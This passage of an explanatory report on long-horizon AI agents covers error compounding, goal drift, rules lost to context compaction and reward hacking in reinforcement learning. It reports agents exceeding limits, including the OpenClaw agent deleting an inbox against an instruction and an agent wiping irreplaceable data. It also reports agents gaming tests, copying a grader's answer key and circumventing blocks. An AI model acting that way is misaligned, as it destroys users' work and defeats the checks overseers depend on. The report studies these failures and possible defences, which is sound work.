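The formula pⁿ gives a step after a mistake the same chance of success as any other step. In practice, an agent that has edited the wrong file may run tests on that file, misread the results and then try to fix something that was working.

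Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how bad this can get for a system that learns by imitating an expert. Suppose the system errs with probability ε in situations the expert would reach. After an error it is somewhere the expert never went, and in the worst case it gets every later step wrong. An error at the first of T steps then spoils T steps, an error at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is at most

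ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2,

which grows with the square of T. With ε = 0.1%, the limit is about 5 wrong steps in a run of 100 and about 20 in a run of 200. If the system always gets back on track within u steps, the limit is roughly uεT instead. For u = 5, that is half a wrong step in a run of 100 and one in a run of 200.

The quadratic figure is an upper limit, so errors may grow more slowly in practice. Today's agents also learn from their own attempts through reinforcement learning, so they have practiced in situations that follow a mistake. How fast their errors accumulate depends mainly on whether they recover from them.

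#### When a model sees its own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's mistakes make it more likely to make others, even when they don't make the next step harder. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model in the first test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

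The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the model's answers were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted the turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an entirely correct record, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it somewhat. The more errors they put in, the further accuracy fell. They call this *self-conditioning*. It may arise because language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, so errors in the record make further errors more likely.

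Larger models handled long tasks better, but they were no better at handling their own earlier mistakes. Qwen3 models that reasoned through each turn before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer to those answers. For models without reasoning, removing old turns helped, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

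Even when an agent reasons, its earlier mistakes can still affect later steps by changing the environment it works in. If it deletes a folder at step 40, the folder is missing at step 41, however carefully it thinks. The running-total test excludes this kind of effect by design.

#### Mistakes in real runs

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science. People marked the first mistake in each run, counting a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from any path to a solution. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake.

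Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of error after a correct step and a 60% chance after a wrong one, a ratio of 12. A first mistake then starts a run of 2.5 wrong steps on average, and in the long run about 11% of steps are wrong instead of 5%. If the chance after a correct step is only 0.5%, the same ratio hardly matters, because the agent still gets the next step right 94% of the time after a mistake. With the same ratio, an agent that rarely errs therefore makes fewer first mistakes, and each one leads to fewer further mistakes.

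The ratio doesn't prove that one mistake causes the next, because a difficult part of a task would also produce several wrong steps in a row. Comparing attempts at the same task removes some of this ambiguity. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) studied 515 cases in which a model tried the same task three times, succeeding at least once and failing at least once. For each task, Lee listed the tools used in a majority of other models' successful runs. After an agent called a tool not on the list, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be off the list too. By this measure, successful and failed runs looked alike for the first half and differed clearly only near the end.

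Lee concludes that agents fail through gradual drift rather than a single mistake. But an agent already in trouble may well start trying unusual tools, in which case the unusual calls are a symptom of the failure, not its cause. The measure also records only which tools an agent used, so an agent that opened the wrong spreadsheet with the right tool at step 3 would have looked normal. That could explain why failures seem gradual in Lee's study, while Rahman and colleagues often found one early mistake that the agent never corrected.

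#### Profits and collapses

If mistakes lead to more mistakes, an average score can hide the difference between runs that go well and runs that fail. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests an agent on running a simulated vending machine for months. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a small daily fee. Each task is simple. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, started with $500 and finished with about $2,200 on average over five runs, but its worst run ended with $476 and no sales.

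Every model had some runs that collapsed. Typically the agent misread a delivery date or forgot an order, acted as if the stock had arrived, and then spent the rest of the run on a problem that didn't exist. Agents rarely recovered. The collapses did not tend to begin when the model's working memory filled up, so that probably wasn't the main cause. These models are now old, and the dollar figures are a poor guide to how current ones would do. But someone who had seen only the average would have expected a steady, modest profit, and most owners would not have got one.

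### Noise and drift

Over many steps, consistent errors add up faster than random ones. Suppose an agent enters receipts in an account book, and each entry is off by an independent random amount. The errors average m = 1 cent too high, with a standard deviation of s = 10 cents. After n entries, the total is too high by nm on average, which is the *bias*. The standard deviation of the total is s√n, which grows more slowly because independent errors partly cancel.

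With m = $0.01 and s = $0.10:

| Entries | Bias in the total | Scatter in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.01 | $0.10 |
| 25 | $0.25 | $0.50 |
| 100 | $1 | $1 |
| 400 | $4 | $2 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $10 |

If the errors in a series of entries are independent, with a mean of m = 1 cent and a standard deviation of s = 10 cents, the accumulated bias overtakes the typical random error after (s/m)² = 100 entries. Someone who checked 25 entries would probably miss the one-cent bias, because the average of 25 entries varies by about two cents from sample to sample. After 10,000 entries, the bias accounts for almost all of the total error.

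A slightly wrong proxy acts like the extra cent. If an agent's idea of tidiness makes it a little too willing to archive borderline messages, each decision may be defensible, but the errors all favor archiving. Averaging the totals from 25 independent runs would cut the random scatter to a fifth but leave this bias unchanged.

Bias takes longer to outweigh random error if errors persist from one entry to the next. If each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation halves with each further step, the variance of the total roughly triples, and bias outweighs random error after about 300 entries instead of 100. A small, steady bias can therefore go unnoticed for longer when mistakes cluster.

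### The "hot mess" argument

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked which kind of error dominates when AI models fail. One fear about advanced AI is that it will competently pursue a goal nobody intended. The alternative is that it will fail like a badly run factory, through accidents that serve no goal at all. The researchers gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

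error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's typical result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half had more incoherent errors than the shorter half, with about the same accuracy.

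The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models became more consistent in their errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers conclude that failures on long, complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

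This looks like the opposite of the account-book example, where error-incoherence is s²/(s² + nm²) and falls from 99% for one entry to 50% for 100 and 1% for 10,000. The results differ because the example has a small, constant error in the aim, while Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers and believe that the goals were specified properly, so little of that kind of bias could accumulate. They warn that where training goals are badly specified, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. For the same reason, they argue that their results make research on reward hacking and badly chosen goals relatively more important.

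Their coding test also could not have detected much of what goes wrong with proxies. It counted any solution that passed every unit test as correct, so an agent that gamed the tests would have been scored as having no error, although its work was useless. Varied results also don't rule out a constant aim. An agent might delete a failing test in one run and hard-code the expected answer in another, trying to satisfy the check both times.

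#### The replies

The paper drew several critical replies on the forum LessWrong. In the most detailed, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that incoherence is a ratio and so doesn't measure the size of the error. If a better model cuts its squared bias from 0.09 to 0.01 while its variance stays at 0.01, its total error falls from 0.10 to 0.02, but its incoherence rises from 10% to 50%. By the same definition, a broken program that always prints the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that in most of the experiments incoherence stayed level or fell as models grew, and that a small model's bias often reflects what it can't do rather than what it is trying to do.

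A reply from the paper's side accepted part of this. It said the word "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, and agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for AI safety.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the finding on length itself. A short argument may be able to support only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long one can make any of them look plausible. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, regardless of which model answered it. This doubt is reasonable for multiple-choice questions but applies less clearly to the coding tasks, where longer sequences of actions also gave less consistent results.

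The post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a way to find out why an agent's results vary. An agent may have lost track of something it read earlier, may never have looked for a fact it needed, or may have known everything relevant and chosen badly. One could take a failed run, put the relevant information back just before the bad decision, and see whether the agent now decides well. If not, one could prompt it to look for more information first. Any remaining failures would be attributed to the agent's aims. The post predicts that these would be few, but nobody has yet run the test on the hot mess paper's data.

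The length result is the best supported part of the paper, and it fits the evidence that mistakes spread. Long runs may still steadily pursue the wrong goal, though. A user could check for this by running the same job 20 times from the same starting point. If the agent misfiles different messages each time, the problem is mostly noise, and more care or a second attempt may fix it. If it makes the same mistake every time, such as archiving the school newsletter, the user needs to correct the goal.

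### Re-reading, checkpoints and rollback

The simplest way to stop errors accumulating is to compare the work with reality. If the agent checks its account book against the bank balance after every 25 entries and corrects the difference, errors can accumulate over at most 25 entries, giving a bias of about 25 cents and a scatter of about 50 cents. An agent that has sent commands to move 600 newsletters should count the newsletters in the folder, because the mail server may have rejected some of the commands.

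The comparison has to use something outside the agent's own account. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents' runs. Software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered anyway, because error messages and test results exposed the mistakes. Agents operating a computer noticed more of their errors but got less useful feedback, and stayed stuck. Recovery depended on the task and its feedback, not on the harness.

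Re-reading only keeps a run close to whatever the agent reads, so it can't make up for a bad proxy.

A *checkpoint* is a verified saved state, and a *rollback* returns the work to that state after a failure. For example, an agent might have a task of 1,000 steps and a 99% chance of getting each step right. Each check takes as much work as five steps and is always correct. The agent repeats the steps since the last checkpoint until they pass.

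| Steps between checkpoints | Expected work, in steps |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,660 |
| 20 | 1,530 |
| 100 | 2,870 |
| 1,000 (one check at the end) | 23 million |

With only a final check, the agent would almost never complete the task correctly. With a check every 20 steps, it needs about 50% more work than a perfect agent running without checks. Checking more often adds more work than it saves.

These figures depend on how reliably the check catches faulty sections. If it misses one in ten, about 2% of the sections that pass are wrong, and the chance that all 50 are right is about 33%. That is far better than the 0.004% chance of a perfect run without any checks, but much worse than 50 passing checks would suggest. Because the agent retries each section until it passes, the remaining errors are the ones the check missed.

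Experiments support restarting from a good state. In Zhao's arithmetic test, the model made many more errors in the second half of a 48-step task. When it was given steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate fell to that of a short task. Lee estimates that if the third of runs that had strayed furthest from the usual tools were restarted three quarters of the way through, their success rate would rise by 8.8 percentage points. Lee calculated this from existing runs and did not test it, and each restart throws away most of a run's work.

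Rolling back also requires knowing where the run went wrong, because if the mistake came before the last checkpoint, the agent returns to a state that already contains it. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, and the best got it right in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Scout, a much smaller model they trained on examples labeled by people, did better. When they used Scout to choose among several attempts at the same task, success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a benchmark of work in a computer terminal, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repairs and from 50.1% to 53.2% on biology data. Choosing among finished attempts is easier than repairing one because it doesn't require separating the good steps from the bad.

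Some actions cannot be undone. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest folder it could find. The folder held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to run. The project then built successfully, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. A checkpoint would have helped only if it had included that folder and the agent could not have deleted the backup too. A checkpoint cannot unsend an email, so a harness has to stop the agent before an irreversible step.

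Restoring the files may not stop the agent from repeating its mistake if its working memory still contains the false belief that caused it. The harness can delete the failed attempt from the record, much as Sinha and colleagues deleted old turns, and leave a short note of what went wrong. But a harness that deletes too much may also remove the user's instructions.

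## How goals and limits get lost during a run

A language model keeps no memory between tool calls, so before each action the harness sends it a text containing the *system prompt* (its standing instructions), the user's request and a record of the run so far. If the user's limits drop out of that text, or the model stops giving them weight, the agent continues without them.

### What fits in an agent's memory

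The *context window* is the most text a model can read at once. Anthropic's recent models can read a million tokens, according to its documentation for Claude Code. If each of the 4,000 messages in the user's inbox takes 500 tokens, the whole inbox takes two million, which is too many for even these models to read at once.

When the context window is nearly full, most harnesses use *context compaction*, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary. Claude Code then rereads up to five of the files it had been using and reloads most of the instructions it started with. But it loads rules that apply only to certain folders when it opens a file there, so compaction summarizes those rules along with the rest of the run. A larger window delays compaction but doesn't change how it works.

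Suppose the user writes, "Suggest what to delete, but don't delete anything until I say so." The agent reads 1,500 messages and lists 600 that it would delete. The context window fills up, and the harness asks a model to summarise what the agent needs in order to continue. The 600 messages clearly matter, and so do the 2,500 still to read. The rule about waiting has had no effect yet, because the agent hasn't tried to delete anything. It is one sentence from the start of the run, and nothing in the last hundred tool calls refers to it. So the summary might leave it out and read, "Tidying the inbox. Identified 600 messages for deletion. 2,500 left to review."

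All of that is true, but a list of suggestions now looks like a to-do list, so an agent that reads it has good reason to delete the 600 messages.

Developers usually judge compaction by whether the agent can still complete its task. This is a proxy for keeping everything the agent needs, and a summary that omits a rule the user set can still score well on it. The loss is also hard to reverse, because each new summary builds on the last. If each compaction has a 90% chance of keeping the rule, the chance that it survives seven of them is about 48%.

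### Rules that compaction erases

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured what happens when agents lose rules this way. Each test session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A long stretch of harmless work followed, and then a request to break the rule, for example by sending a contract to an outside lawyer. Software checked whether the agent's final tool call broke the rule. Seven models each attempted nine such tasks three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 sessions.

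No model broke a rule when it could see the full record. After one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions, compared with 47% when they had never received it. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5, with Gemini 3.5 Flash at 4%.

Whether the agents broke the rule depended on whether the summary kept it. They never broke it in the 90 sessions where another model judged that the summary had kept the rule, but they did in 38% of the 315 sessions where it judged that the summary had dropped it. Such judgements are imperfect, but Chen also tested the effect directly by editing a summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of cases when the summary omitted it, and in none when Chen put it back into the same summary.

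GLM-5.1's good record came from how it wrote summaries. It broke 7% of rules when working from its own summaries and 53% when working from DeepSeek's. A developer who has a cheaper model write the summaries could therefore make a careful agent unreliable.

Compaction increased violations most for rules that a model would have no other reason to follow. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models are already trained to refuse many requests that would break general safety rules. Most limits on an inbox are more like the spending limit, since a model can't learn from training that this user wants to approve deletions.

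The 30% figure depends on the design of the test. Chen used very short summaries, and when the length limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. Every session also included a request for the forbidden action, which an ordinary run might not. But a long run may go through many compactions, and after four the violation rate reached 78%. The problem also appeared in software that developers use. With LangMem's summarising component, DeepSeek broke the rule in 95% of 20 runs and GLM-5.1 in 70%.

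### Rules that fade while still in view

A model can also stop following a rule that is still in its context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested 12 models in a scripted debugging session. Early on, each model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five forbade something, such as using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the model had to write a report on the incident. In some sessions, Gamage also padded the context with 20 long tool descriptions.

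Mistral Large 3 followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, though it included the incident number every time. Two of the three other models with detailed results showed the same pattern, while Gemma 4 followed nearly all the rules throughout. The sessions reached only about 35,000 tokens, far below these models' context limits.

Gamage's explanation is that the growing text draws the model's attention away from the rules. This doesn't fully explain why bans fade faster than requirements. Requirements may last longer because each reply that follows one gives the model an example to copy, while obeying a ban leaves no such example. A supervisor who checked only for the incident number would conclude that the agent was still following its instructions, even if it had begun to break the bans.

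Gamage used a rule about bullet points as a stand-in for more serious rules, and did not test whether a ban on revealing passwords fades at the same rate. Chen's results suggest that the password ban would fade more slowly, because safety training supports it.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its long-running models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs, and that a model trained to remember them kept acting as its users wanted for longer. OpenAI gave no figures, so it is unclear how much the training helped. It is also unclear whether the models lost the instructions in compaction or ignored them while they were still in context.

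### When the goal itself drifts

*Goal drift* is a change, during a run, in the goal an agent is in effect pursuing. Arike, Donoway and colleagues studied it with a simulated investment fund in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025). The system prompt gave the agent one of two goals, raising profits or cutting the emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock suited only one goal, so the agent's purchases showed which one it was pursuing.

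Over 30 trading quarters, the agent received emails from investors who disliked the fund's direction, news of competitors doing better, and unrelated technical questions. If it started buying the wrong stocks, it also received news praising its strategy. None of these messages contained an instruction to change its goal.

The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent spent on the right stocks without pressure, minus the share it spent on them under pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score would be 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

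When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, compared with 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions. Adding a few sentences saying that this was the agent's "one and only goal" removed nearly all the drift. That is an easy fix for a fund with a single aim, but few users want an agent to ignore everything except its main goal.

In a second experiment, the agent had to pursue profit for 2 to 64 quarters as a temporary step, then return to cutting emissions and sell the polluting stocks it had bought. All of these runs used the stronger wording.

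| Model | Drift under pressure (profit goal, plain wording) | After a temporary goal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 0.9 | Bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, but often kept the old ones in the hardest setting |
| GPT-4o | Above 0.9 | Drifted more after longer temporary phases |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.5–0.6 | Bought the right stocks unless under pressure, but increasingly failed to sell the old ones |
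| GPT-4o mini | 0.5–0.6 | Drifted substantially after 16 quarters |

Agents were generally worse at undoing their earlier work than at choosing the right new stocks. Asking the agents what goal they were following could also have exposed the drift in most of them. When the researchers asked this at the end, the models that had drifted most were the most likely to name the wrong goal or a mixture of the right and wrong goals.

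#### Copying its own record

Arike and colleagues tested several explanations for the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they then replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replies. They concluded that agents tend to continue whatever pattern their record contains, much as a model makes more mistakes when its record includes its own earlier ones.

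The random strings are weak evidence for this, because an agent that copies gibberish can't place any trades, which is scored as drift. Few of the correlations were statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive. In a more convincing test, they erased the record at the end of the temporary phase but kept the system prompt and the agent's stocks. Drift then no longer increased with the length of that phase.

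Erasing the record helped here because the goal was in the system prompt, which stayed. In Chen's tests, it did harm because the harness erased the rule too. Compaction can therefore free an agent from a bad habit or make it forget a limit, depending on where the user's instructions are.

#### Newer models

Arike, Donoway and colleagues warned in *Technical Report* (2025), an earlier version of the study, that its test was too easy for stronger models. Menon, Saebo and colleagues confirmed this in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), where models from 2025, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed almost no drift in the 30-quarter test under pressure.

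The researchers then had the same models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally drifted further. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually recognised the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across all versions of the experiment. Every takeover in this test started from the same GPT-4o mini run, so the results may depend on it. In a second simulation, where agents decided the order in which a hospital saw patients, most models recovered.

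Many people might hand work over this way, such as by starting a job with a cheap model and passing it to a better one when the job goes wrong. The better model will work more reliably if it receives the original instructions and the current files without the full record of the first attempt.

Changing an agent's instructions partway through a run can fail for the same reason. Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 quarters, changing the goal from profit to emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched.

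#### Coding agents

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) looked for drift in more realistic work. An agent handled 12 programming requests in a row under a standing rule, while the code contained comments with arguments against the rule. In one setting, the agent had to save time by reusing an earlier login check, and the comments gave security reasons not to. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking it in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it.

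The agents mostly drifted towards security and privacy rather than away from them. The user had explicitly ruled out an extra security check, though some other users might welcome one. In one exception, comments about the value of complete data led Grok to export personal records without anonymising them. Because the comments accumulated during the run, the experiment can't separate the effect of the run's length from that of the growing pressure.

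### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her own computer, to look through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as telling it, "don't action until I tell you to".

This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent began deleting messages in bulk. A screenshot reproduced by Willison (2026) shows a comment in one of its commands about a plan to "trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15" except what was on a list to keep. Yue sent messages to stop it, but they didn't work, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down. Windows Central reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound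 great*, reports that it deleted the entire inbox.

According to Yue, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. This explanation fits Chen's experiments closely but is not proven. Yue had earlier deleted instructions that told the agent to be proactive, and wrote that she might have missed one. It is also possible that the summary kept her instruction and the agent ignored it. To find out, someone would need to read the summary, then rerun the agent from that point with the instruction put back.

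Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after Yue's later messages, which weren't part of the summary. Perhaps the harness didn't deliver them until the agent had finished what it was doing.

If Yue is right about the cause, the weeks of success did not test for this danger, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. A better trial would give the agent the rule, force a compaction, and check whether the agent still asks before deleting. Claude Code, for instance, has a command that compacts the record.

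Afterwards the agent apologised and wrote the rule into its saved memory. Whether that helps depends on how its harness handles saved memory after the next compaction.

### Keeping limits in force

#### Restating them

The simplest remedy is to repeat the rule, which restored compliance in Gamage's experiments when done before compliance had dropped too far. It is hard to know when to repeat it, though. Gamage estimated that Mistral Large 3 fell below 50% compliance with a rule after 10.6 turns, but the uncertainty ranged from 5 turns to almost 17, and a user would want to act well before compliance fell that low.

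Chen had the harness reinsert the rule verbatim after every compaction. Violations fell to zero for all seven models. The rule was about 47 tokens long, less than 0.5% of a typical record when harnesses compact it. The agents didn't become overcautious either. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was somewhere in the full record.

The method needs a quotable rule, so it can't protect a limit that the user never stated. The harness may also miss a limit stated casually, such as "oh, and leave my sister's emails alone". The method also doesn't settle who may change a rule. When a planted message posed as an official update cancelling the rule, violations rose from zero to 17%.

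#### Storing them outside the conversation

The user can also put the rule somewhere that compaction doesn't touch. Chen gave three models the same rules in different places and compared violations before and after compaction.

| Where the rule was | Rise in violations after compaction |
|---|---|
| System prompt | 0 points |
| Saved memory | 45 points |
| User's message | 50 points |
| Result of a tool call | 33 points |

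Saved memory did almost as badly as an ordinary message because the harness compacted it too. In Claude Code, a rule in a project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, survives compaction because the harness reloads the file.

This keeps the rule in view but doesn't make the model obey it. The coding agents in the study by Saebo and colleagues also had their rule in the system prompt, but GPT-5 mini still came to ignore it.

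#### Enforcing them in the harness

A harness can enforce some limits without relying on the agent's memory. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model called a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that are dangerous or that break limits the user has stated in conversation, such as "don't push until I review" (pushing uploads code to a shared repository). But Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that compaction can remove the message containing the limit. Both the agent and the classifier could then lose the limit at once.

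Anthropic recommends a rule in the settings for a lasting guarantee. An "ask" rule makes the software request the user's approval every time, and a "deny" rule blocks the action. This advice comes from a product manual rather than an experiment, but a similar check on tool calls in *MasDrift* reduced unauthorised actions.

With deletion blocked this way, an agent that lost its instructions could still label the wrong messages, but the user would lose none of them. The block has to cover every way to reach the forbidden result, because an agent that can't use the delete command may still write a script that does the same thing. OpenAI's long-running model took an hour to find the gap that let it post to GitHub.

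Software can easily enforce "delete nothing", but it can't reliably tell which messages are about family. A limit that depends on that distinction has to remain a written instruction, which the model may forget or misread. The harness can still make such mistakes reversible, for example by moving every message the model deletes to a folder that only the user can empty.

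## How training teaches agents to aim at the check

OpenAI's long-running model took an hour to get around a block that had made earlier models give up. An agent can learn a habit like that in training. Developers give a model many practice tasks, score its attempts, and use *reinforcement learning* to make the behavior that scored well more likely.

In much of this training, a program computes the score by running tests or comparing the final answer with the right one. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of reward hacking that this method rewards the answer regardless of the steps that led to it.

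### One score for every step

Suppose a practice run contains 200 tool calls and ends with a single score R, which is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model's internal settings then move in the direction

(R − R̄) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the model gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ, and R̄ is the average score of attempts at the same task. The factor R − R̄ is the same for every step. If the run passed and the average is 0.4, training pushes all 200 actions up with a weight of 0.6, including a pointless search at step 12 and an edit to a failing test at step 150.

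The pointless search does little harm over time because it turns up about as often in failed runs as in successful ones, and training on the failed runs makes it less likely again. The edited test doesn't cancel out, because it is the reason the run passed. With enough runs, reinforcement learning is good at finding the steps that raise the score, but the score doesn't show whether those steps were legitimate.

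Training strengthens persistence in the same way. Suppose the system denies the agent access to a file it needs. If the agent stops and reports this, the task is unfinished and it scores 0. If it looks for another way in and succeeds one time in five, it scores 0.2 on average, so training favours looking for another way in. The user wants this when the obstacle is a broken link but not when it is a deliberate limit, and the score is the same in both cases. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

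### How a rare shortcut takes over

Suppose an agent is learning to fix bugs. In 5% of its attempts, it writes code that only returns the expected answers for the tested inputs, which always passes. In the other 95%, it tries to fix the bug and passes 40% of the time. After each round, training sets the frequency of each approach to its share of the passing runs.

| Round of training | Attempts using the shortcut | Tests passed | Bugs really fixed |
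|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 43% | 38% |
| 1 | 12% | 47% | 35% |
| 2 | 25% | 55% | 30% |
| 3 | 45% | 67% | 22% |
| 4 | 67% | 80% | 13% |
| 5 | 84% | 90% | 7% |
| 6 | 93% | 96% | 3% |

A developer who watched only the pass rate would see it more than double.

Each round multiplies the odds of the shortcut by its pass rate divided by honest work's pass rate, here 1/0.4 = 2.5. This is a version of the *replicator equation*, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how strategies spread through a population. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sums up the equation as "grow what is above average" and describes it as the limit of several standard learning rules as their updates become very small.

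The shortcut spreads fastest where honest attempts usually fail. If honest attempts pass 90% of the time, the shortcut takes 28 rounds to reach half of all attempts, but if they pass 10% of the time, it reaches 84% after two rounds. The example is pessimistic in holding the honest pass rate at 40%. Real training also makes the agent better at fixing bugs, which shrinks the shortcut's advantage, so the outcome depends on whether the agent gets good at fixing bugs before the shortcut spreads.

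A check can stop shortcuts from spreading if it catches enough of them that they pass less often than honest work. If honest work passes 40% of the time, the check has to catch more than 60% of shortcuts. On hard tasks, where honest work might pass only 10% of the time, it has to catch more than 90%.

Training also can't reward a shortcut that the model never tries. At the same 2.5-fold growth, a shortcut that starts at one attempt in a million would overtake honest work after 16 rounds, but developers would need about a million attempts to see it once. The research group Geodesic uses a toy model to study these "rich-get-richer" dynamics. For this reason, it focuses on what a model is like before reinforcement learning starts.

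### Models before and after reinforcement learning

The most direct test is to compare a model before and after this training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) does this for four pairs of open models in eight settings. In one, the model works in customer service and has to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. A model aiming for good ratings will leave out the link more often when the customer is angry. In another, the model has to summarise articles, but one of the files is empty and the check covers only the format of the answers. Making up a summary for the empty file counts as gaming.

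In all four pairs, the later version gamed the task 32% to 170% more often than the earlier one. The smallest rise was for OLMo 3, whose earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits training mostly on maths and coding problems. But some of the earlier versions had trouble getting far enough in the harder settings to cheat, so part of the rise reflects greater ability.

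*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested agents with tools on four kinds of work, such as searching logs and speeding up programs. Each task had an honest solution but also allowed shortcuts. In one task, the agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls if done honestly. An agent running OpenAI's o3 instead used two calls to list the files, find the grader's index of the answers, and copy them.

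Two of the 13 models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from the same base model. V3 was then trained mainly on example answers, and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. They completed similar shares of the tasks (78% and 81%), but V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The confidence intervals don't overlap, since V3's runs from 0.1% to 2.6% and R1-Zero's starts at 10%. The comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the difference, because R1-Zero also lacked V3's training on examples. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always lead to high rates, as two Claude models trained partly with it took no shortcuts on the standard tasks.

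Thaman then made the honest solutions harder and left the shortcuts as they were. The typical honest solution grew from 12 tool calls to 23, and all 13 models cheated more often, including the two that had not cheated before, whose rates rose to 1.8% and 1.2%. A low cheating rate on easy tasks is therefore a poor guide to an agent's behavior on harder ones.

Longer chains of tasks also led to more shortcuts. The rate was low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. The fifth task in each chain was the first scored by a hidden test, so the agent could no longer confirm that its work would pass. This suggests that the agents took shortcuts because they couldn't verify their work, and that length mattered mainly because longer chains included tasks with hidden tests.

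### Learning to please the grader

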